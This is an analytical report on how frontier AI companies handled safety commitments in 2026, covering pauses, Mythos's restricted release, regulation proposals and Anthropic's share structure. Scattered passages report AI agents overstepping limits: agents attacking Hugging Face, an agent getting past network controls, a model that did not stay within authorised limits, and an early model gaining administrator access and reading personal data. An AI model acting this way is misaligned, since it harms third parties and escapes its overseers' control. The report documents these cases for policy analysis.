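Anthropic also says it gave something in return. It did not lower any safeguard already in place. It now publishes Risk Reports, which cover some models used only by its own staff, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals. Its policy now also promises to try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. The roadmap's goals are not binding, but the company has met several. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic set that goal and judged the result itself.

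In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI defends itself by pointing to its actions. It writes that since the Hugging Face attack it has required stronger evidence of good behaviour during training, a safety review before each new stage, and training without live internet access. It says these requirements slow its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it has held back.

Much of this is persuasive. Companies could not have written good rules in 2023 for every model of 2026, and a promise offers no protection if nobody expects the company to keep it. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause on its own. They were critical of version 3.0 at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it.

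The defence is weaker on accountability, because a disappointing Risk Report may pass unnoticed in a way that a broken pause commitment would not have. Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic believes no company can act alone, it should have pushed harder for regulation. It has since campaigned for mandatory testing, which partly answers this criticism. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now regard every laboratory's safety promises as worthless. Calling them all worthless goes too far, since Anthropic kept the expensive ASL-3 protections. But people had chosen to trust the company partly because of a promise that turned out to be optional, and Williams and Freund fault it for never correcting the impression that the promise was binding.

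### Competition and the other causes

Donald Trump's permissive government cannot have started the retreats, because they began under Joe Biden. OpenAI had already ended its military ban, dissolved its superalignment team and reportedly withheld the team's chips, and Anthropic widened its exception three months before Biden left office. Trump's return mattered because companies that had hoped the government would eventually impose binding rules on their rivals could see that it would not do so soon.

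Legal duties have replaced some promises but not the promise to pause, which SB 53 does not require developers to include in their frameworks. The law may even encourage companies to write vaguer rules, because a company can now be penalized for breaking its own rules. This incentive could have influenced Anthropic, which rewrote its policy eight weeks after the law took effect, but this explanation is not strong because Anthropic handles its legal obligations in a separate document.

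Fear of China shows more clearly in Google's reasons for military work than in the changes to safety frameworks. The competitor clauses apply to any developer, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are one another's closest rivals. Executives' personal ambition is harder to rule out as a cause. An executive who wants to be the first to build superintelligence would resist a pause even if it lost the company no customers, and outsiders could not distinguish this from market pressure.

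One rough way to separate the two is to compare companies with different sources of money. If dependence on customers and investors were the main threat to safety, companies that depended on them least should do best. The Future of Life Institute's scores for July 2026 do not follow that pattern:

| Developer | Main source of money in mid-2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors and paying customers | 2.66 |
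| OpenAI | Investors and paying customers | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's profits, mostly from advertising | 2.01 |
| Meta | Profits from advertising | 1.32 |
| xAI | Elon Musk's other companies and investors | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Investors and business customers | 0.33 |

How careful a company is probably depends more on what its founders believe, and what they told their first employees, than on where its money comes from. The two companies that most needed outside money to survive were the first to make safety commitments. Google could have funded a long pause from its profits, yet it adopted a competitor clause before OpenAI did. DeepSeek had little need to please investors and published almost nothing about frontier risk. Mistral and Anthropic both depended on investors and business customers, but Anthropic ended up among the most careful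 companies and Mistral among the least.

That does not rule out competition as a cause of the retreats. A score measures how careful a company is at one moment, while the argument that competition erodes commitments is about change over time. Four of these companies had some form of pause commitment in their own frameworks, and all four weakened it, whether they were rich or dependent on investors. Google is profitable but still faces competition, since people who ask a chatbot their questions may stop using its search engine. DeepSeek had never promised to pause. Mistral had made that promise by signing the commitments at Seoul, but it never published a framework, so outsiders had no later wording to compare with it.

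Over the same three years, competition intensified, models became more dangerous, federal policy changed direction and the companies learned how hard their thresholds were to measure. Any of these changes could have produced much the same pattern, and four companies are too few to separate the causes with confidence. The companies also watched and copied one another, so their retreats were not independent. A written policy also doesn't determine what a company will do. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, nine months after it had withdrawn its promise to pause.

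## When companies held back in 2026, and what it cost them

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all loosened their written promises to hold back dangerous models, but in 2026 each still delayed or restricted one. These decisions are the best evidence against the claim that competition steadily weakens safety, because no rival had to wait with them. The evidence is much stronger when a company stops before anything has gone wrong, because it is more clearly giving something up. A company that stops after its agents have broken into someone else's computers may have little choice.

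### Anthropic's four-month delay of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not release it to the public. Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and turn them into working attacks. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) points out that OpenAI did so because it didn't know what GPT-2 could do, whereas Anthropic had tested Mythos and knew.

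Anthropic had planned to release Mythos in February but held back wider access for four months, according to Dario Amodei's account in *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. In a post quoted by the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, Amodei said Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

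Safety may not have been the only reason. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power influenced the decision, since Anthropic's chatbot had been down for about 27 hours over the previous 90 days (98.73% availability). Bloomberg, in a report relayed by iPress.ua's *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, adds that limited access makes it harder for Chinese companies to copy the model. If Anthropic could not have served many more customers, it gave up less revenue than a four-month delay suggests. But if a chip shortage had been the only reason, Anthropic could have sold Mythos to the highest bidders. Instead, it chose partners who could repair widely used software and offered them $100 million in credits.

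At first, outsiders had to trust Anthropic and its partners about how dangerous Mythos Preview was. R&D World cites Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who complained that Anthropic had not said how often the model reported flaws that did not exist. In CAISI's later tests, Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5 at building browser attacks, which supports Anthropic's claim that the model was dangerous. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got past Anthropic's access restrictions on the day of the announcement.

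### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. It also paused its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August according to its own *Path to Astra*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped jobs in its research clusters that used frontier models and could execute code or reach the internet. The company then reviewed these jobs one by one, and many Astra jobs were still on hold in mid-August.

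OpenAI said the stricter security had caused significant costs and delays to its research, but gave no figure. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI also would not say when the slowdown had begun or would end. The title of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* suggests that Meta was speeding up at the same time.

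OpenAI paused in August partly to fix a problem, since it could hardly have kept training agents in the environments from which they had just attacked another company. But it also acted on early signs that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks, before anyone had used the model to do harm. This may not have been entirely voluntary either, because California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow its own framework.

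In September, after another agent got past network controls, OpenAI paused the remaining training and testing of its most capable models wherever they used tools. It later said this had come "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. This is a clearer case of restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI had a model ready to sell and cancelled its release over how it behaved in tests. OpenAI kept selling other models, and had launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September.

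Anthropic took similar steps after its own agents' breaches. It paused riskier training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams stopped developing new features, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Fortune (2026) dates the first of these moves to April, before Anthropic told the public about any breach.

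### Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. A staged launch may reflect caution, a shortage of chips or both, so this is weak evidence of restraint. If caution was the reason, it did not last long. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account hostile to Anthropic, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", which would be a reason to slow down.

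Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He mentioned the delay while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down together. He told companies to police themselves without waiting for permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. The delay supports his argument only if safety was the real reason, and he had an obvious interest in saying it was.

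### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September. In the first essay he had proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. The sequel proposes legislation and lists what Anthropic had done by itself. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Freedom Bunker describe the main measures:

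- Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable.
- It moved dozens of technical staff from training and related teams to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 others.
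- It began to confine its most sensitive models to computing clusters that few people can use.
- It is holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters get better at catching misuse.

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the training delay, which he called "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is almost half of it. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, so a six-week delay may now lose as much progress as a twelve-week delay used to. However, Anthropic is not giving up all of that progress, because its smaller research projects continue. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied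 by January.

The 14-day rule is less of a burden. If Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March, safety and security staff can use it in their research immediately, but the teams that make models more capable must keep using the previous model until 15 March. If the company trained four models a year, those teams would go without the newest one for 56 days in total. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. With four models a year and a 90-day wait, researchers would nearly always be one model behind.

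### Whether outsiders can check the dates

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough to go ahead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the next weeks on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

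Anthropic also kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It restricted Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC, according to Freedom Bunker. The training delay therefore cost Anthropic little in immediate sales. It will affect sales later if the next model reaches customers after a rival's.

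There is some evidence that the delay is real. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its listing, Anthropic said it had recently delayed pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to strengthen protection against theft of its weights. It also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress compared with its competitors. A company has little reason to invent a delay that might put off investors weeks before it sells them shares. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and so believes that Anthropic did postpone something. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false.

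The prospectus gives theft as the reason, while Amodei also mentions alignment. Protecting model weights from theft reduces frontier risk, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property, so the company might have done some of this work without any concern for the public. METR's embedded evaluators could settle much of the argument by confirming the original schedule and checking who uses a new model in its first 14 days. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety research, but does not say that anyone checks who uses the model during those 14 days.

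The cases compare as follows:

| Case | What the company held back | Incident first? | What outsiders had to go on | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos | Wider access, for four months | No public one | Partners' reports, later CAISI's tests | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| OpenAI, August | Some training, for two weeks or more | Yes | OpenAI's account | Research delays |
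| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | Yes | OpenAI's account | "Real competitive cost", no figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Poor results in internal tests | Press report and OpenAI's account | Sales of a new model |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Wide access at launch | None known | Google's announcement | Unknown |
| Meta, Muse | A launch | None known | Zuckerberg's statement | Unknown |
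| Anthropic, November | Pretraining, for at least six weeks | Yes, in the summer, but not the cause according to Amodei | Essay and prospectus | Up to six weeks of a lead |

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the strongest evidence of voluntary restraint, because it came months before the company disclosed that its agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The November training delay is weaker evidence because, although Amodei says no incident prompted it, the breaches disclosed in the summer had already given Anthropic reason to improve its security. The August and September pauses mainly show that OpenAI reacts to failures. Where the length is known, the restraint lasted weeks or months. This suggests that companies will give up part of a lead, but it isn't evidence that they would let a rival overtake them for good.

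### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

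They suggest measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model reads text it has not seen before and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). OpenAI takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, averages these over the whole text and reverses the sign:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

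A lower score means better predictions. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but says the company does not know what they will be.

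A perplexity score leaves developers less room to argue about its meaning than a verbal threshold does, but they can still argue about which text to use. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), and rivals cannot run their models on that code. The measure also misses what a model learns after pretraining. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time, which is presumably why the company wants to combine it with other tests.

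Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is fair, since it does not yet forbid anything. But publishing the scores did put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because rivals can now see how far it has come. Staff at METR, who have criticised Anthropic for redacting similar information, welcomed the disclosure.

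### Pressure from employees and the public

In July, 1,134 employees of the leading companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It said that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, so the letter was not simply a staff revolt against management. Executives who signed will find it harder to tell worried employees that nothing is wrong.

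A few days before the September essay, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning about the threat AI poses to humanity. Soon afterwards, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported Amodei's call to slow down. The resignation did not necessarily prompt the essay, but companies that compete for a small number of researchers have good reason to keep them from leaving in protest.

The public was also becoming impatient. A week before OpenAI announced its August pause, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg demanding that they stop development. More than a hundred people protested outside Anthropic in San Francisco. On 12 November four non-profits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that they asked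 a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models until safety measures catch up.

These pressures make it harder to tell what the companies would have done on conscience alone. They also show that companies face outside pressures besides the market. A company can lose customers if it delays, but it can also lose staff and face lawsuits if it goes ahead.

### Why companies say they cannot slow down alone

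The July letter also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. OpenAI made the same argument in its November statement. It said it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It wanted shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind.

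ABC News notes that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, and the 2026 delays show that they can do so alone for a while, but a long delay is different. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post imagined Anthropic believing that powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops it and a 60% chance if a rival does. On those figures, dropping out would make the world less safe, but any company can persuade itself that it is the careful one, and OpenAI could use the same figures about Anthropic.

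Slowing down together also carries a risk under American antitrust law that slowing down alone does not. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, which now operates as SpaceXAI. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this made paid subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that the leaders of the other three companies endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* adds that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July letter.

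Public praise for the same essay does not prove that anyone made a deal. The suit has continued, though, and by mid-November a judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI's case from the others' (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). Besides this suit, which alleges that they slowed down together, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX now face another alleging that they went too fast.

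When Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver, Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one before starting work. He is right about anything a company can do alone, such as admitting evaluators or publishing test results. His point does not extend to companies agreeing on a shared limit on how fast they develop AI, and Trump, who dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as "a HOAX", seems unlikely to grant a waiver for that.

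The September plan has advanced furthest on embedded evaluators, because each company can act by itself. Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access about a month after promising it. But thezvi thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality", since both hold back information to protect their trade secrets. If evaluators cannot see enough to confirm that one company is keeping its word, its rivals have less reason to follow.

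### The charge that the rules would protect the leaders

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to make companies at or near the frontier assess risks before training a new model as well as before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit the companies. Companies would also have to host embedded evaluators, and wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The government could stop the training or release of a model that had passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

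Critics see these proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford testing, evaluators and a mandatory wait, while a newcomer would have to meet the same requirements with far less money. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, worries that the leading companies would write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could stop it.

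The cost argument is weaker than it looks, because any company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a few evaluators. A wait of up to 90 days would hurt Anthropic too, since Amodei says the leading companies are only a few months apart. Le Pogam's concern about who writes the rules is harder to answer, because an agency would need the companies' expertise to set the thresholds.

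Anthropic's lobbying adds to that concern. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the leak, an Anthropic policy manager said the company would revise the part about state laws, and six weeks later Amodei opposed broad federal limits on those laws in his essay. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may ask for weaker rules in private than in public. The bill it supports once the new Congress meets in January will be better evidence of its position than the essay.

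## Whether investors and stock market listing will change company priorities

Anthropic made its safety promises as a private company that could choose its investors. Since 19 November 2026 anyone has been able to buy its shares, including people who care only about financial returns. Shareholders usually influence a listed company through votes, lawsuits and the share price. Anthropic's founders have kept control of the votes, so pressure to put money ahead of safety will have to come mainly from elsewhere.

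### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic sold about 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Each Class A share carries one vote. But a single Class F share, owned by Founder LLC, always carries 50.1% of the vote on ordinary shareholder matters, however many new shares Anthropic issues.

The seven members of Founder LLC are Anthropic's co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Each founder also owns ordinary shares carrying about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the founders hold about 61% of the votes, while the people who bought shares in the offering hold roughly 7%.

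thezvi describes five classes of share:

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% on ordinary matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees, mostly in proportion to shares they have pledged to charity | Special matters only |
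| N | Google, Amazon and others | None on most matters |

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to keep the company from focusing only on profit. The trust is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They can replace most of the board, but they do not set strategy or run the company, so they cannot directly order it to hold back a model.

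The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, according to thezvi, who regards it as a body for good corporate governance more than for AI safety. Anthropic's original 2023 description allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The Trust is therefore a weak check if the founders lose interest in safety, unless employees side with the trustees, which they might do because many of them joined for Anthropic's mission.

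Founder control can also end. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which draws on the final prospectus, reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days, the company takes back the Class F share after a further 450 days, or about 18 months in all. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, based on the October version, puts the total at about three years. Either the terms changed or one account is wrong. In both accounts the Trust keeps its power to choose most directors, and that power would matter more once founder control ended.

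### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law does not set how much each should count. The law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, as long as a person of sound judgement could have approved it. Directors could therefore usually defend a costly delay, but could often defend a release too.

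Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, the threshold was about 24,100 shares. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with Claude could sue over the harm, but they couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the public purpose. Directors must also report to shareholders on that purpose at least every two years, though the law doesn't require them to publish the report or have it audited.

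### If a safety delay cost a quarter's revenue

Suppose that in 2027 tests suggest a finished Anthropic model is too dangerous to release, and waiting three months would cost the company $5 billion in sales.

1. Amodei and the responsible scaling officer, another co-founder, would decide first, if Anthropic still follows the procedure in its 2025 policy. At the offering price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but that still leaves each of them with about $4 billion.
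2. The board could overrule them or replace Amodei as chief executive. The Trust elects most of the directors, and Founder LLC has the deciding vote on the others.
3. The trustees could remove directors who insisted on releasing the model. Changing a board takes time, though, and the company might release the model first.
4. The founders and employees could then try to overrule the Trust.
5. Public shareholders could sell their shares, complain, or sue if they thought the directors had failed to balance the company's duties or had misled them. They could not outvote the founders.

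Shareholders therefore cannot force Anthropic to release a model early or stop it from releasing one they think is too dangerous. Much the same people make release decisions as before the listing, and Anthropic warns investors that these people's decisions may hurt the share price.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus because doing so helps protect them from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence of concern. Even so, risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

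*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a September draft of the filing, called safety work "resource-intensive" and said it must divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. The company was unsure what return its safety spending would bring and did not disclose how much it spent.

The closest published figure is from September, when Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use of Claude took at least $5.9 billion of computing in the first half of 2026. If safety received 6% of that, it cost about $360 million, or 2% of revenue. The real figure could be quite different, because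 one week may not be typical and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work.

Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that staying at the frontier involves a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Pauses in training could also delay revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic also said it believed the market would reward reliable and secure AI. That may be true of safety features that customers notice, but the reward would not make up for a missed release.

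Anthropic described recursive self-improvement as a danger because flaws could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect, and new models might arrive faster than the company could test them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But according to thezvi's close reading, having AI build better AI is also the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors have therefore funded the process that Amodei now asks Congress to slow down. The two positions are consistent if every competitor has to slow down together, but they give Anthropic a strong reason not to slow down much on its own.

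Listing has at least made Anthropic disclose more. Hindustan Times reports that the prospectus describes test sessions, lasting between 10 and 34 hours, in which four models reached real computer systems. In one session, an early model gained administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal data. Anthropic must now report to investors regularly and can face lawsuits if it misleads them, which gives outsiders a new check on its claims.

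### The computing bill

Anthropic left its total computing commitments blank in the October prospectus, so journalists added up the deals and got different totals. Reuters, in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, used the September draft. So did the Wall Street Journal, whose figures appear in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reports Fortune's total, and Tom's Hardware calculated its own from the October text.

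| Reported total | Relayed or calculated by | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | CNA | Deals with six partners, from the September draft |
| Over $600 billion | Asianet Newsable | Draft commitments, including smaller cloud companies |
| $542–567 billion | UA.News | $417 billion in agreements, plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | Tom's Hardware | Every deal named in October, including maximums and estimates |

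Most of these differences are easy to explain. Reuters' six partners were Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, xAI and the chip maker AMD. Adding about $86 billion for the cloud companies Nscale and Lambda gives roughly $604 billion, which matches the Journal's total. By October, larger deals with SpaceX, Microsoft and Google had raised the total to about $657 billion. Tom's Hardware also included the $125–150 billion of reserved capacity. Fortune's figure is harder to reconcile because it groups the agreements differently.

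The totals matter less than how much Anthropic would still have to pay if its plans changed. It owes about $431 billion to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and according to Tom's Hardware it can leave those deals only if the supplier defaults or seriously breaks the contract. Anthropic can cancel the SpaceX deal, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If Tom's Hardware has the terms right, the Los Angeles Times is wrong to count the SpaceX deal among those Anthropic cannot cancel.

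Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest supplier deals with stated amounts will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, or about $66 billion without the SpaceX deal. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, so at that rate payments to the other four suppliers would eventually equal almost all its revenue. However, the payments will rise gradually, and revenue grew 45% in that quarter alone. Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing, so it could easily afford a few weeks of lost sales.

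A longer delay would be harder to afford because most customers pay for what they use, while much of the computing bill is fixed. For example, a company with quarterly revenue of $20 billion and a computing bill of $17 billion would have a $3 billion surplus. If it held back a model and revenue fell by 25%, it would have a $2 billion deficit. If it could also cut its computing bill by 25%, it would still have a surplus of $2.25 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned that slow growth could strain its finances and increase the risk of default.

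Lenders and suppliers can exert this pressure without votes. Anthropic's bonds are rated one notch below investment grade, and the company will probably need more computing power than it has ordered. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply its computing power and sell its models to their customers, but they also compete with it. They could favour their own models if Anthropic's fell behind.

Market pressure discourages companies from delaying a release more than from delaying training. Anthropic uses the same chips to train models and serve customers, and says customers want more than it can supply. If it stops a training run, it can use the chips to serve more customers, and it loses sales only months later, when the next model is late. If it holds back a finished model, it has already paid for the training and loses sales immediately.

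### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day Amodei announced the training delay, WPXI reports. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes that many funds copy, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Those funds had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

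Index buying does not always raise a share price. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. Anthropic's share price had already swung widely, closing at $97.17 on its first day and later falling below the $83 offering price. Part of the news was also old, because the prospectus had disclosed a training delay a month before.

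The rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the six-week delay as a disaster, but it is weak evidence of how they would react to a six-month delay, or to one that let OpenAI take the lead. Anthropic's first results as a listed company will be a better test, because investors will have sales figures to compare with its caution.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has stronger legal protection for safety than Anthropic, at least on paper. In October 2025 it became a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit foundation, which held about 26% of the shares and appoints the directors. Delaware's attorney general set conditions for the change. The directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues, and a committee of the foundation can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds.

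But a body with full legal power can still be forced to back down, as happened at OpenAI. When its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and the board gave in within days. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School about companies that let guardians of a mission override investors. Fried thinks OpenAI's conversion did not solve the underlying problem. OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until at least 2027, but if it lists, the foundation will face more shareholders.

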